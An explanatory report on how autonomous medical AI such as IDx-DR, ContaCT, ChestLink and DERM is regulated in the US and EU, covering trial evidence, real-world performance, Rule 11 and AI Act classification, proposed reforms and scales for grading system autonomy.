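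Two months before the IDx-DR decision, the FDA authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which analyses CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for a blockage that causes severe strokes. When the software detects a suspected blockage, it sends an alert to a specialist's phone. Radiologists still read every scan in the usual way, according to the decision summary in Innolitics' *ContaCT* (2018).

| | IDx-DR | ContaCT |
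|---|---|---|
| Specialist who reads every image | None | Radiologist |
| Effect of a missed case | Patient waits 12 months | No alert, and the usual reading continues |
| Effect of a false alarm | Patient goes to a specialist | Specialist looks at the scan and dismisses it |
| Main evidence on accuracy | Trial with 900 patients in clinics | 300 existing scans |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 87.4% and 89.5% | 87.8% and 89.6% |
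| Risk class | II | II |

The two programs have almost the same accuracy and the same risk class, but ContaCT only speeds up a specialist's reading, while the other program replaces it. The evidence and the special controls reflect this difference in autonomy. Viz.ai had to show that ContaCT's alerts save time. In 44 cases that ContaCT correctly identified, the alert came about seven minutes after the scan on average, compared with 59 minutes in standard care. The regulation for ContaCT's device type also specifies that the software must not remove any case from the radiologist's queue.

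The FDA's argument about missed strokes assumes that radiologists read scans as promptly as they would without the software. If a hospital treated the absence of an alert as reassurance, a stroke the software missed would do more harm than the FDA's summary allows for.

### Later products and different cameras

Eyenuk's EyeArt received 510(k) clearance on 3 August 2020 under the same regulation as IDx-DR, according to the letter in Innolitics' *EyeArt* (2020). The software also reports whether the disease is severe enough to threaten sight. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 942 patients, EyeArt had about 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for more than mild disease.

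AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, needs only one photograph of each eye. The FDA cleared it in 2022 for the desktop camera that IDx-DR uses and in 2024 for a handheld one. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, report 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity with the desktop camera, and usable results for 99% of patients. This may be an advance on IDx-DR, as they say, but the percentages imply that only about 57 patients in the trial had the disease, and the confidence interval for sensitivity (83% to 97%) overlaps with the one for IDx-DR. The two trials also tested different patients.

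The handheld cameras show why the FDA ties an authorisation to particular equipment. Digital Diagnostics adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera, which captures less of the retina and produces images with lower contrast. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the company's new trial at eight primary care sites. According to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, sensitivity with that camera was 81% and specificity 82%. AEYE Health reports almost no loss of accuracy with a different handheld camera, so portability alone does not explain the drop.

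### Liability and payment

A doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has good reason to worry about being blamed for a wrong reading. Digital Diagnostics responded by accepting liability in its contracts. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

A contract of this kind settles whether the company or the clinic bears the cost, but it does not stop a patient from suing the doctor. It is also unlikely to protect a doctor who ignores a positive result or tests someone outside the authorised population, since those are not software errors. Unlike the special controls, the contract gives the company a financial reason to care about accuracy after the sale.

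Payment was another obstacle, because insurers normally pay a doctor to interpret an image and here no doctor does. In the United States, a billing code for the test, CPT 92229, took effect on 1 January 2021. CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic* explains that it pays for automated analysis at the point of care "without physician interpretation". (Billing categories can also serve as a rough scale of autonomy.)

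The test needed more than the code. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) reports that the American Diabetes Association supported autonomous AI for the eye examination in its 2020 standards of care. The body that sets quality measures for US health plans also changed its wording so that these tests would count towards a plan's score.

### Uptake

Few clinics adopted the technology in its first years, even with authorisation, a billing code and professional support. Shah and colleagues searched TriNetX, a US database of patient records, for a 2024 study in *JAMA Ophthalmology*. *Doctors rarely use AI-assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that AI accounted for 0.09% of eye examinations among almost five million people with diabetes. Shah and colleagues called the use of these systems "nascent", according to *Slow uptake of AI systems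 for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024), from the AOP, a British association of optometrists.

CRSToday describes "broad deployment" in clinics and pharmacies, and Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. Both could be true despite the low share, because a clinic can own a camera and rarely use it. Current use may also be higher, since the database study covers only the years up to 2023.

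KFF Health News attributes the slow adoption of medical AI partly to regulation, insurance coverage and technical obstacles. It quotes a patient who used to take a bus to a specialist and wait a week for results but now gets them in minutes.

### Whether referred patients see a specialist

Patients benefit from a correct referral only if they attend the appointment. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined six studies from four countries and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as under the usual arrangements. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low because the effect varied widely between studies and publication bias was possible. Some clinics also added reminders or phone calls, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase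 came from the AI.

Two of the studies used IDx-DR. In a randomised trial with young people, 16 of the 25 patients whom the software referred (64%) saw a specialist within six months. In the comparison group, clinicians advised all 83 patients to have an eye examination, and 22% did. The gap is partly because the referred patients had been told that a test was abnormal, while the comparison group had been told that a check-up was due. In the other study, at a US university eye institute, 35.5% attended within 90 days, compared with 12.0% when people graded the images remotely.

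A trial in Rwanda, using different software, isolated the effect of faster results. Attendance was 51.5% among patients who got their result immediately and 39.6% among those who waited several days. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics, also found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care.

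Non-attendance can matter more than the software's errors. Of the 105 people correctly referred in the earlier example, 38 would not see a specialist at an attendance rate of 64%, and 68 would not at 35.5%. The software itself misses 15. (Some patients in the second study may have gone later or elsewhere, so 68 is probably too high.)

### Performance in use

The share of patients who get a usable result can fall far below the 96.1% in the trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for only 63.4% of the 875 patients tested at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain images for 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%.

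The procedure is probably the main reason. The German team used no eye drops, because dilation carries a small risk for some patients, and did not retake photographs rejected by the software. In the US trial, almost the same proportion of patients as in the German study, 64.7%, had acceptable photographs at the first attempt. The university eye institute in the review by Leigh and colleagues also used no drops, and 35.0% of its images were ungradable. A clinic that omits the eye drops and repeat photographs is not really following the procedure that the FDA assessed.

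Image quality also depended on practice. One medical student in the German study produced unusable images for 46.9% of patients on the first day, for none on the fourth, and for 18.8% after a break of 196 days. The special controls require a training programme but do not mention refresher training.

When the software gave a result, it tended to overestimate how severe the disease was. The version in Germany, authorised under European rules, grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination, it overestimated severity in 41.0% of patients and underestimated it in 4.8%. Some of the overestimates would make no difference in the United States, where the software does not separate mild disease from none. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) reports a similar tendency for disease that needs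 referral, with a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 68.5%. At a prevalence of 12%, that specificity would mean about 277 needless referrals per 1,000 patients instead of 82.

### How much the software decides

IDx-DR is autonomous in one step of a longer process. A clinician orders the test, a staff member takes the photographs, and the software makes the finding. A physician then reads the result and advises the patient. If the patient follows up a referral, an eye specialist examines them and decides on treatment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* therefore defines "autonomous" here as interpreting images without a physician's review at the point of care, not as giving a final diagnosis.

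That description fits positive results better than negative ones. In the example of 1,000 patients, the software refers 187, and a specialist can correct its mistakes in those who attend the appointment. The other 813 are told to return in a year, and for most of them, only the software assesses their photographs.

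## Finding the risk class under European Union law

A company that wants to sell an eye-screening program like IDx-DR in the European Union has to find the program's risk class under Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation, where Rule 11 covers most software. It cannot rely on the FDA's class II classification.

The first step is to establish that the software is a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states, explains how in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), also known as MDCG 2019-11. Under this guidance, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, it does more than store, send or look up data, and it acts for the benefit of individual patients.

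European law has no equivalent of the four US criteria that exempt some decision support. The MDCG's examples of devices include a program inside a patient record system that recommends treatments and warns doctors about drug interactions. The heart failure list that the FDA leaves unregulated would therefore be a device in Europe, even if doctors could check the basis for every recommendation.

### Rule 11 step by step

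Rule 11 assigns classes as follows:

1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa.
2. It rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
3. It rises to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
4. Software that only monitors the body is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
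5. All other software is in class I.

If several rules fit a product, the strictest one applies. Software that controls medical hardware cannot be in a lower class than the hardware.

Very little software reaches the fifth step, because almost any medical program provides information that someone uses to make a decision. The MDCG says the first step is "generally applicable" to all medical device software. Its examples of class I are an app that predicts ovulation for people trying to conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking. Makers can certify their own software only in class I, so it matters commercially that so little software qualifies.

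Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a decision might cause, regardless of whether a person reviews the output first. Suppose one program drafts a report on a brain scan for a radiologist to correct, and another issues the report without review. A wrong decision about a stroke can kill the patient, so the text of the rule puts both programs in class III.

Almost any medical decision could contribute to a death in unlucky circumstances, so "may cause", read literally, covers nearly all of them. The MDCG narrows it to decisions that are "reasonably likely" to have such an impact if the software's information is wrong, although "reasonably likely" does not appear in the regulation.

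### How the guidance brings the software's role back in

The MDCG also uses a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose risk categories the FDA dropped from its own guidance in 2022. The forum's 2014 framework combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information, which has three levels:

- Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads directly to treatment or establishes a diagnosis.
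- It drives management if it aids a diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease.
- It informs management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering any action soon.

The table below gives the EU class for each combination, with the forum's category from I to IV in brackets. It also shows where three products fall.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
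|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III (IV): stroke diagnosis from images | IIb (III) | IIa (II): ranked list of chemotherapy options |
| Serious | IIb (III): IDx-DR | IIa (II) | IIa (I) |
| Non-serious | IIa (II) | IIa (I) | IIa (I) |

The stroke and chemotherapy programs are examples from the MDCG guidance. A bad choice of chemotherapy can kill, so the text of Rule 11 alone points to class III for the chemotherapy program. The guidance puts the program in class IIa, two classes lower, because the program only ranks options for a health professional.

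The risk class of IDx-DR is a matter of judgement. Retinopathy is serious rather than critical because it progresses slowly, and the software's finding amounts to a diagnosis, so the table puts the software in class IIb. But using it to decide who needs a specialist also resembles sorting patients or detecting early signs, which would put it in class IIa. Someone who ignored the table could argue for class III, because blindness is irreversible.

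The guidance does not settle such arguments, because the MDCG describes the table as illustrative and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The revision of 17 June 2025 did not change the approach. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications but no substantive changes.

The columns are also an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because they rank information by how much it matters to the decision, not by whether anyone checks it. The MDCG puts software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms in class IIb because depression is serious and the score is a diagnosis. The software would stay in that class even if a psychiatrist reviewed every score.

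### Rule 22: devices that diagnose and treat

Rule 22 is much closer to a test of autonomy. It puts a treatment device in class III if the device has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". Examples include a defibrillator that analyses the heart's rhythm and decides whether to give a shock, and a system that measures blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump.

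The MDCG applies the rule to software for cognitive therapy. A program that assesses a patient's depression and adapts the treatment itself is in class III. If a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the same assessment, the program is in class IIa, two classes lower.

Rule 22 does not cover software that only diagnoses, however independently it works, so it does not apply to IDx-DR, which provides no treatment. The two MDCG examples about depression also fit together awkwardly. The MDCG puts a program that only scores depression in class IIb, but puts one that assesses depression to help a specialist choose therapy in the lower class IIa, because it regards the first as diagnosing and the second as driving clinical management.

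### Two products that decide alone

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reads chest X-rays and issues the final report itself when it finds nothing abnormal. It leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. Oxipit obtained a class IIb CE mark for it in 2022. The company first runs ChestLink on a hospital's past X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and then lets it report alone.

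*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would have reported 130 X-rays without a radiologist, and 10 of those were abnormal. The radiologists' original reports identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays by the same standard. ChestLink missed fewer because it flags X-rays very readily, which left more than 90% of them for radiologists to report.

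DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions to look for cancer. When hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) first used it, dermatologists checked the lesions it judged harmless. In 2025 the company obtained a class III CE mark that covers use without that check. The same year NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS in England, recommended DERM for three years on condition that services collect more evidence. One gap in the existing evidence was DERM's accuracy on black and brown skin.

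DERM's Class III classification fits the MDCG guidance, which gives software that analyses images for melanoma as an example of that class. ChestLink's lower class is harder to explain, because both products can clear a patient without a specialist seeing the image, and both could miss a cancer. One possible reason is that the doctor who ordered a chest X-ray can still consider the patient's symptoms, while a patient whom DERM clears may leave the cancer service altogether. Notified bodies may also interpret Rule 11 differently.

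The product's autonomy does not determine its class in either case. Under the text of the rule, a version of DERM that sent every result to a dermatologist could still be in class III. Autonomy affects the evidence the maker needs, because the maker has to support each claim in the intended purpose, and a claim that no specialist is needed is much harder to support.

### High-risk status under the AI Act

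The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second classification. Systems classed as "high-risk" must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes into this category. Under Article 6(1), AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product's conformity. For medical software, that generally means class IIa or above. Rule 11 leaves so little software in class I that most AI medical devices would be high-risk (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, 2026). A program's classification as class I or IIa therefore determines its position under both laws.

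Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are outside medicine, but the list includes triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with these uses if they pose no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
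- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that is relevant to one of the listed uses.

A tool that translates and indexes documents for an official who decides on healthcare entitlements could qualify as preparatory. The maker decides whether the system is exempt and must document its reasons for that decision.

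The exemption resembles the US idea of decision support that leaves the judgement to a person, but it is of little use in medicine. It applies only to systems classed as high-risk through Annex III, so a class IIa program that prepares measurements for a radiologist is still high-risk, however small its role. The exemption also never covers systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health, so a program that ranks emergency patients by their risk of deterioration would not qualify.

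#### The human oversight that Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

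None of this requires a person to approve each output. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, notes that the Act accepts either approval before action or supervisory control. Radiologists could supervise ChestLink by auditing a sample of its reports and switching it off if errors rose, without seeing most of the X-rays it clears. (Data protection law separately restricts some decisions based solely on automated processing.)

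#### The new dates

The high-risk obligations do not yet apply. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* lists the changes:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
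| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices may never face the full requirements. The European Commission's proposal to revise the device regulations would change how the AI Act lists them. Simmons & Simmons conclude that AI devices may then no longer be subject to the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus did not go that far. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* calls the Omnibus's treatment of medical devices a "partial compromise", in contrast to its treatment of machinery.

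### The proposed new Rule 11

The Commission published its proposal on 16 December 2025. A Commission official said the change to Rule 11 was meant to align software classes better with clinical risk, as RAPS reported. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), software would start in class I instead of IIa, and the forum's vocabulary would become part of the law:

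- Class III would cover output for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb would cover output for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, and output that drives management in a critical one.
- Class IIa would cover output for a non-serious situation, output that drives management in a serious one, and output that informs management in a critical or serious one.

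Lawyers and industry disagree about whether this would lower the risk class of any software. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) describes it as widening the lower risk classes. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* finds that it largely confirms the present position, in which almost all medical software is in class IIa or higher. COCIR argues that class I would be impossible, because critical, serious and non-serious situations all lead to a higher class.

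The disagreement arises because the proposal mentions driving and informing management but never treating or diagnosing. COCIR is right if "a non-serious situation" covers every kind of output for a minor condition. But the same reading would undermine the distinctions between the other classes. A program that merely informs management in a critical situation would fit the descriptions of both class III and class IIa, and the strictest applicable rule would put it in class III.

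The text makes more sense if each unqualified situation refers only to software that treats or diagnoses. The result would then match the current table except in two cells, where software that drives or informs the management of a non-serious condition would fall from class IIa to class I. The Commission probably intended this, but a maker would take a risk by relying on it unless the legislators write it into the text.

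The proposal would also let a maker and its notified body agree in advance on a plan for changes, which the maker could carry out without notifying the body each time. The FDA's special controls for IDx-DR require a similar protocol.

As of early December 2026, the 2017 wording of Rule 11 is still the law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version keeps most of the Commission's proposal and adds some provisions. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (25 November 2026) reports that the Parliament will vote in December. The Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, and the Commission expects adoption in the second quarter of 2027.

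### Whether Rule 11 over-classifies software

The EU's own evaluation of the regulations also found "unnecessary up-classification", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, particularly for software that contributes only indirectly to a clinical decision or has little effect on patients. Involving a notified body takes time and money, which burdens small companies most, and they make up about 90% of the industry. *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), from the European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM), says that certification discourages innovation, especially in software and in devices that hospitals build for their own use.

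COCIR also argues that the rules are inconsistent, since hardware that diagnosed melanoma or stroke would be placed no higher than class IIb. Class III also normally requires a clinical investigation, meaning a new study with patients. COCIR considers this ill-suited to diagnostic software because a large set of past cases with known outcomes may provide stronger evidence. That is reasonable for testing accuracy, but an archive of good images could not have shown whether the inexperienced operators in the IDx-DR trial would take usable photographs.

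COCIR also says the substantive case for putting any independent software in class III is weak. In April 2026 it counted only three class III software products in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. Registration became compulsory only a month later, so the count could easily have missed products. DERM was not among the three, although it already had its class III mark at the time of the count.

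The case for grading by harm is that even simple software can be dangerous. A calculator for chemotherapy doses may need only a few lines of arithmetic, but a mistake in one of them could kill a patient. A notified body can also judge the severity of a disease before the product goes on sale, and that severity stays the same whether the staff are careful or rushed. Severity is therefore a sounder basis for a risk class than a prediction of how attentively people will review the output.

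The current rule is too strict at the bottom of the scale. Software that only sets out options for a minor condition falls in the same class as software that aids the diagnosis of a serious one. Moving the first kind to class I would answer much of the complaint without weakening the regulation of stroke or cancer software. The Commission's text would do this if the legislators clarified it.

#### Grading by professional oversight

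COCIR would rather make the class depend on oversight by a health professional. Under its main proposal, software for a critical condition would be in class III without such oversight and in class IIa with it. Software for non-serious conditions would always be in class I. A program that detects strokes on brain images for a hospital doctor would drop from class III to IIa, while an app that patients use on their own to look for melanoma would stay in class III.

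This would bring autonomy directly into Rule 11, and COCIR argues that authorities can check oversight more easily than the difference between informing and driving. They could check whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. COCIR says oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective".

However, its definition is much looser than that phrase suggests. It includes a doctor who monitors the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard, but approves no individual outputs. ChestLink could meet that definition and fall to class IIa, although no radiologist would look at the X-rays it cleared. A rule that gave credit only for review of each case before anyone acts would avoid this problem.

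COCIR objects to the Commission's text partly because a maker could choose a lower risk class by writing "informing" instead of "driving" in its statement of intended purpose. The same objection applies to COCIR's own proposal, since a maker could just as easily write that a doctor will oversee the output.

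## Placing a system on a scale of autonomy

Since the 1970s, engineers have built scales to measure how much a system does without a person, which neither the FDA's four criteria nor the EU's Rule 11 measures directly. An autonomy level is a rank on such a scale. The scales measure different aspects of autonomy, so one product can rank high on one scale and low on another.

### Who chooses and who acts

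The best-known early scale came from research on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. In the wording that engineers usually quote, which dates from 2000, the ten levels are:

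1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
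10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The FDA's distinction between a list of options and a single recommendation falls between levels 3 and 4. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more for software that can act. If a doctor is called away before answering, the software holds a medication order at level 5 but sends it at level 6.

The scale covers only the decision and the action. A calculator that suggests one dose from three numbers a doctor typed in is at level 4, and so is a program that suggests one after searching ten years of records by itself.

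### How much of each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. A sepsis alarm, for example, gathers and analyses data with almost no human help but leaves treatment to doctors and nurses.

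The result is a profile that gives a level of automation for each stage, rather than one number for the whole system. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose each level separately because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a nurse with a sepsis alarm spends less time looking for signs of infection and more time judging whether alarms are correct.

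### Who watches and who takes over

Carmakers needed to know what the driver must do. The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering body, has six levels:

- At level 0, the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car.
- At level 1, the car controls either steering or speed.
- At level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road.
- At level 3, the car does all the driving under stated conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
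- At level 4, the car needs no rescue under those conditions, because it can bring itself to a safe stop.
- At level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could.

Two parts of the standard carry over well to medicine. Its stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather, resemble the restriction of IDx-DR to one camera and to adults without a previous diagnosis. Its rule about who takes over resembles the instruction to retest or refer a patient whose photographs are unusable.

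Systems that hand over to a person differ in how much time that person has to respond. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the vehicle autonomy levels to AI agents and gives the example of a level 3 surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. The surgeon may have seconds to respond, while a clinic has days to arrange another eye test.

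Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for surgical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements, and at level 1 it guides or steadies them. At level 2 it performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as stitching. At level 3 it also proposes a strategy for the surgeon to choose or approve. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it needs no human. Researchers use these levels to compare experimental machines, as in *Artificial intelligence in the autonomous navigation of endovascular interventions*, a review of systems that steer instruments through blood vessels.

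### How much work remains for the doctor

Insurers have a more practical concern, which is how much of a service the doctor still performs. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes that US doctors use for billing, and since 1 January 2022 these have come with a scale of the "work done by machines". Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, describe its three categories:

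- Assistive software detects something relevant, and the doctor analyses and interprets it. Programs that mark suspicious areas on a breast scan are an example.
- Augmentative software also analyses or measures the data, such as by estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The doctor still interprets the result.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The example is retinal screening.

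The autonomous category has three levels. Software at level I offers options that take effect only if a doctor acts on them. At level II, it initiates a diagnosis or treatment but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At level III, it initiates one without requiring any action from the doctor, who would have to step in unprompted to stop it.

The AMA uses "autonomous" more broadly than this subject usually requires, because Level I includes software whose output has no effect until a doctor acts on it.

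In February 2022, the AMA's coding panel changed the wording of the billing code for retinal screening from "automated" to "autonomous". According to Frank and colleagues, "automated" suggested a more efficient workflow and left it unclear whether anyone had judged that the patient needed the analysis. Michael Abràmoff, a co-author, founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so he had a commercial interest in how the scale treats such software.

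### Scales for AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps between a request and a result, and a person can be involved in any of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user. Its five levels correspond to the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the design must include |
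|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A request or approval before the agent acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | A way to pass control back and forth, and a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | A way to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves consequential actions | Requests for approval, under conditions the user can set |
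| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity log | An emergency off switch |

The paper describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, to show that the level is a design choice. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The level 1 version suggests search terms while the user does the research, and the level 5 version delivers a finished report.

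In this scheme, the "user" is whoever made the request, which could be another AI agent. A hospital agent could rank at level 4 even if the "approver" is a second program and no clinician sees the case. Anyone who uses the scale in medicine also needs to state who the user is.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into a second five-level scale:

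1. The agent works only from text it receives.
2. It uses safe internal tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside records but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting a final document or making a payment.

An agent that prepares medication orders moves from level 4 to level 5 on this scale when it can also send them. A doctor's approval does not return it to level 4, because Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. They argue that agents with more autonomy must have less agency to remain reliable, since people have fewer chances to correct mistakes. They illustrate this trade-off with curves but offer no formula or measurements.

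In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade an agent on autonomy and also on its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. The four grades make up an "agentic profile". Two agents that need equally little supervision can have very different profiles if one only schedules appointments and the other manages a whole clinic.

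#### Medical agents

Researchers published several scales for medical AI in 2026. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. An assisted agent answers requests and drafts reports for a clinician to confirm. A cooperative agent breaks a task into steps and uses tools, but a clinician reviews its output before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs the whole process, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and calls a person only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues say that no current system fully reaches the third level. This is consistent with the AMA's label for retinal screening, because the AMA ranks one service and Zhu and colleagues rank an entire workflow.

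*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* assigns levels mainly by whether a system can carry out a clinical action. Systems can do this only from level 3 up. A level 3 system acts after a clinician starts it, a level 4 system acts within a limited workflow, and a level 5 system carries out the action from start to finish. The framework includes a preliminary checklist, and raters score functions such as perception, planning and execution separately.

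### A scoring procedure

The useful parts of these scales fit into a procedure with four steps.

1. Fix the task. State which patients it covers, where the system works, who uses it, and where the task begins and ends. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, describe clinical AI along eight dimensions, including the condition, the care setting and the authority people assign to the system. They argue that success in one combination is little evidence of success in another.
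2. Score each of the four stages from Parasuraman and colleagues. For each, record whether a person does it, the person and the software share it, the software does it and a person checks, or the software does it and nobody checks.
3. Record who can stop or correct the system, what they can see, and how long they have. Note whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.
4. Report this profile before giving any single number. If a form or contract requires a number, name the scale and the task beside it.

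The scorer should also record the date, the software version and the settings, because any of these can change the answer.

### Two products on three scales

IDx-DR and a hypothetical chart-reading assistant show how the procedure works. The assistant searches each patient's record the night before an appointment. It gives the doctor a one-page summary with trends in test results and a short list of tests that seem overdue, but it cannot order anything.

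| | IDx-DR | Chart-reading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a patient needs an eye specialist | Decide which overdue tests to order |
| Gathering information | Shared: staff take photographs and the software rejects poor ones | Software |
| Analysis | Software, with no specialist's check | Software, and the doctor can check the record |
| Decision | Software recommends referral or a later test | Doctor, from the software's list |
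| Action | Physician and patient | Doctor |
| Who can correct it | Physician, who usually cannot grade the photographs | Doctor, who can open the record |
| Time to correct it | Until the patient leaves, then up to 12 months for a missed case | A few minutes before the appointment |

The next table gives each product's rank on three of the scales.

| Scale | IDx-DR | Chart-reading assistant |
|---|---|---|
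| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 4: suggests one option | 3: narrows the options to a few |
| AMA | Autonomous | Augmentative |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4: user only removes obstacles | 1: user plans and decides |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale places the two products close together in its lower half because neither carries out its own suggestion. The rank doesn't depend on whether the person can judge the suggestion. The AMA scale clearly separates the products because a doctor interprets the assistant's summary, but no one interprets the photographs that IDx-DR analyzes.

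IDx-DR is harder to place within the AMA's autonomous category. A physician has to act on its result, which fits the description of level I. But in Frank and colleagues' table, only levels II and III include recommendations, and IDx-DR's "refer to an eye care professional" is a recommendation.

On the third scale, a system's level depends heavily on how the scorer defines its task. IDx-DR is at level 4 if retaking a blurred photograph counts as removing an obstacle, and at level 5 if it counts as part of working the camera. The assistant rises from level 1 to level 5 if its task is to summarise the record rather than to choose tests, because it does all of that work overnight with nobody involved.

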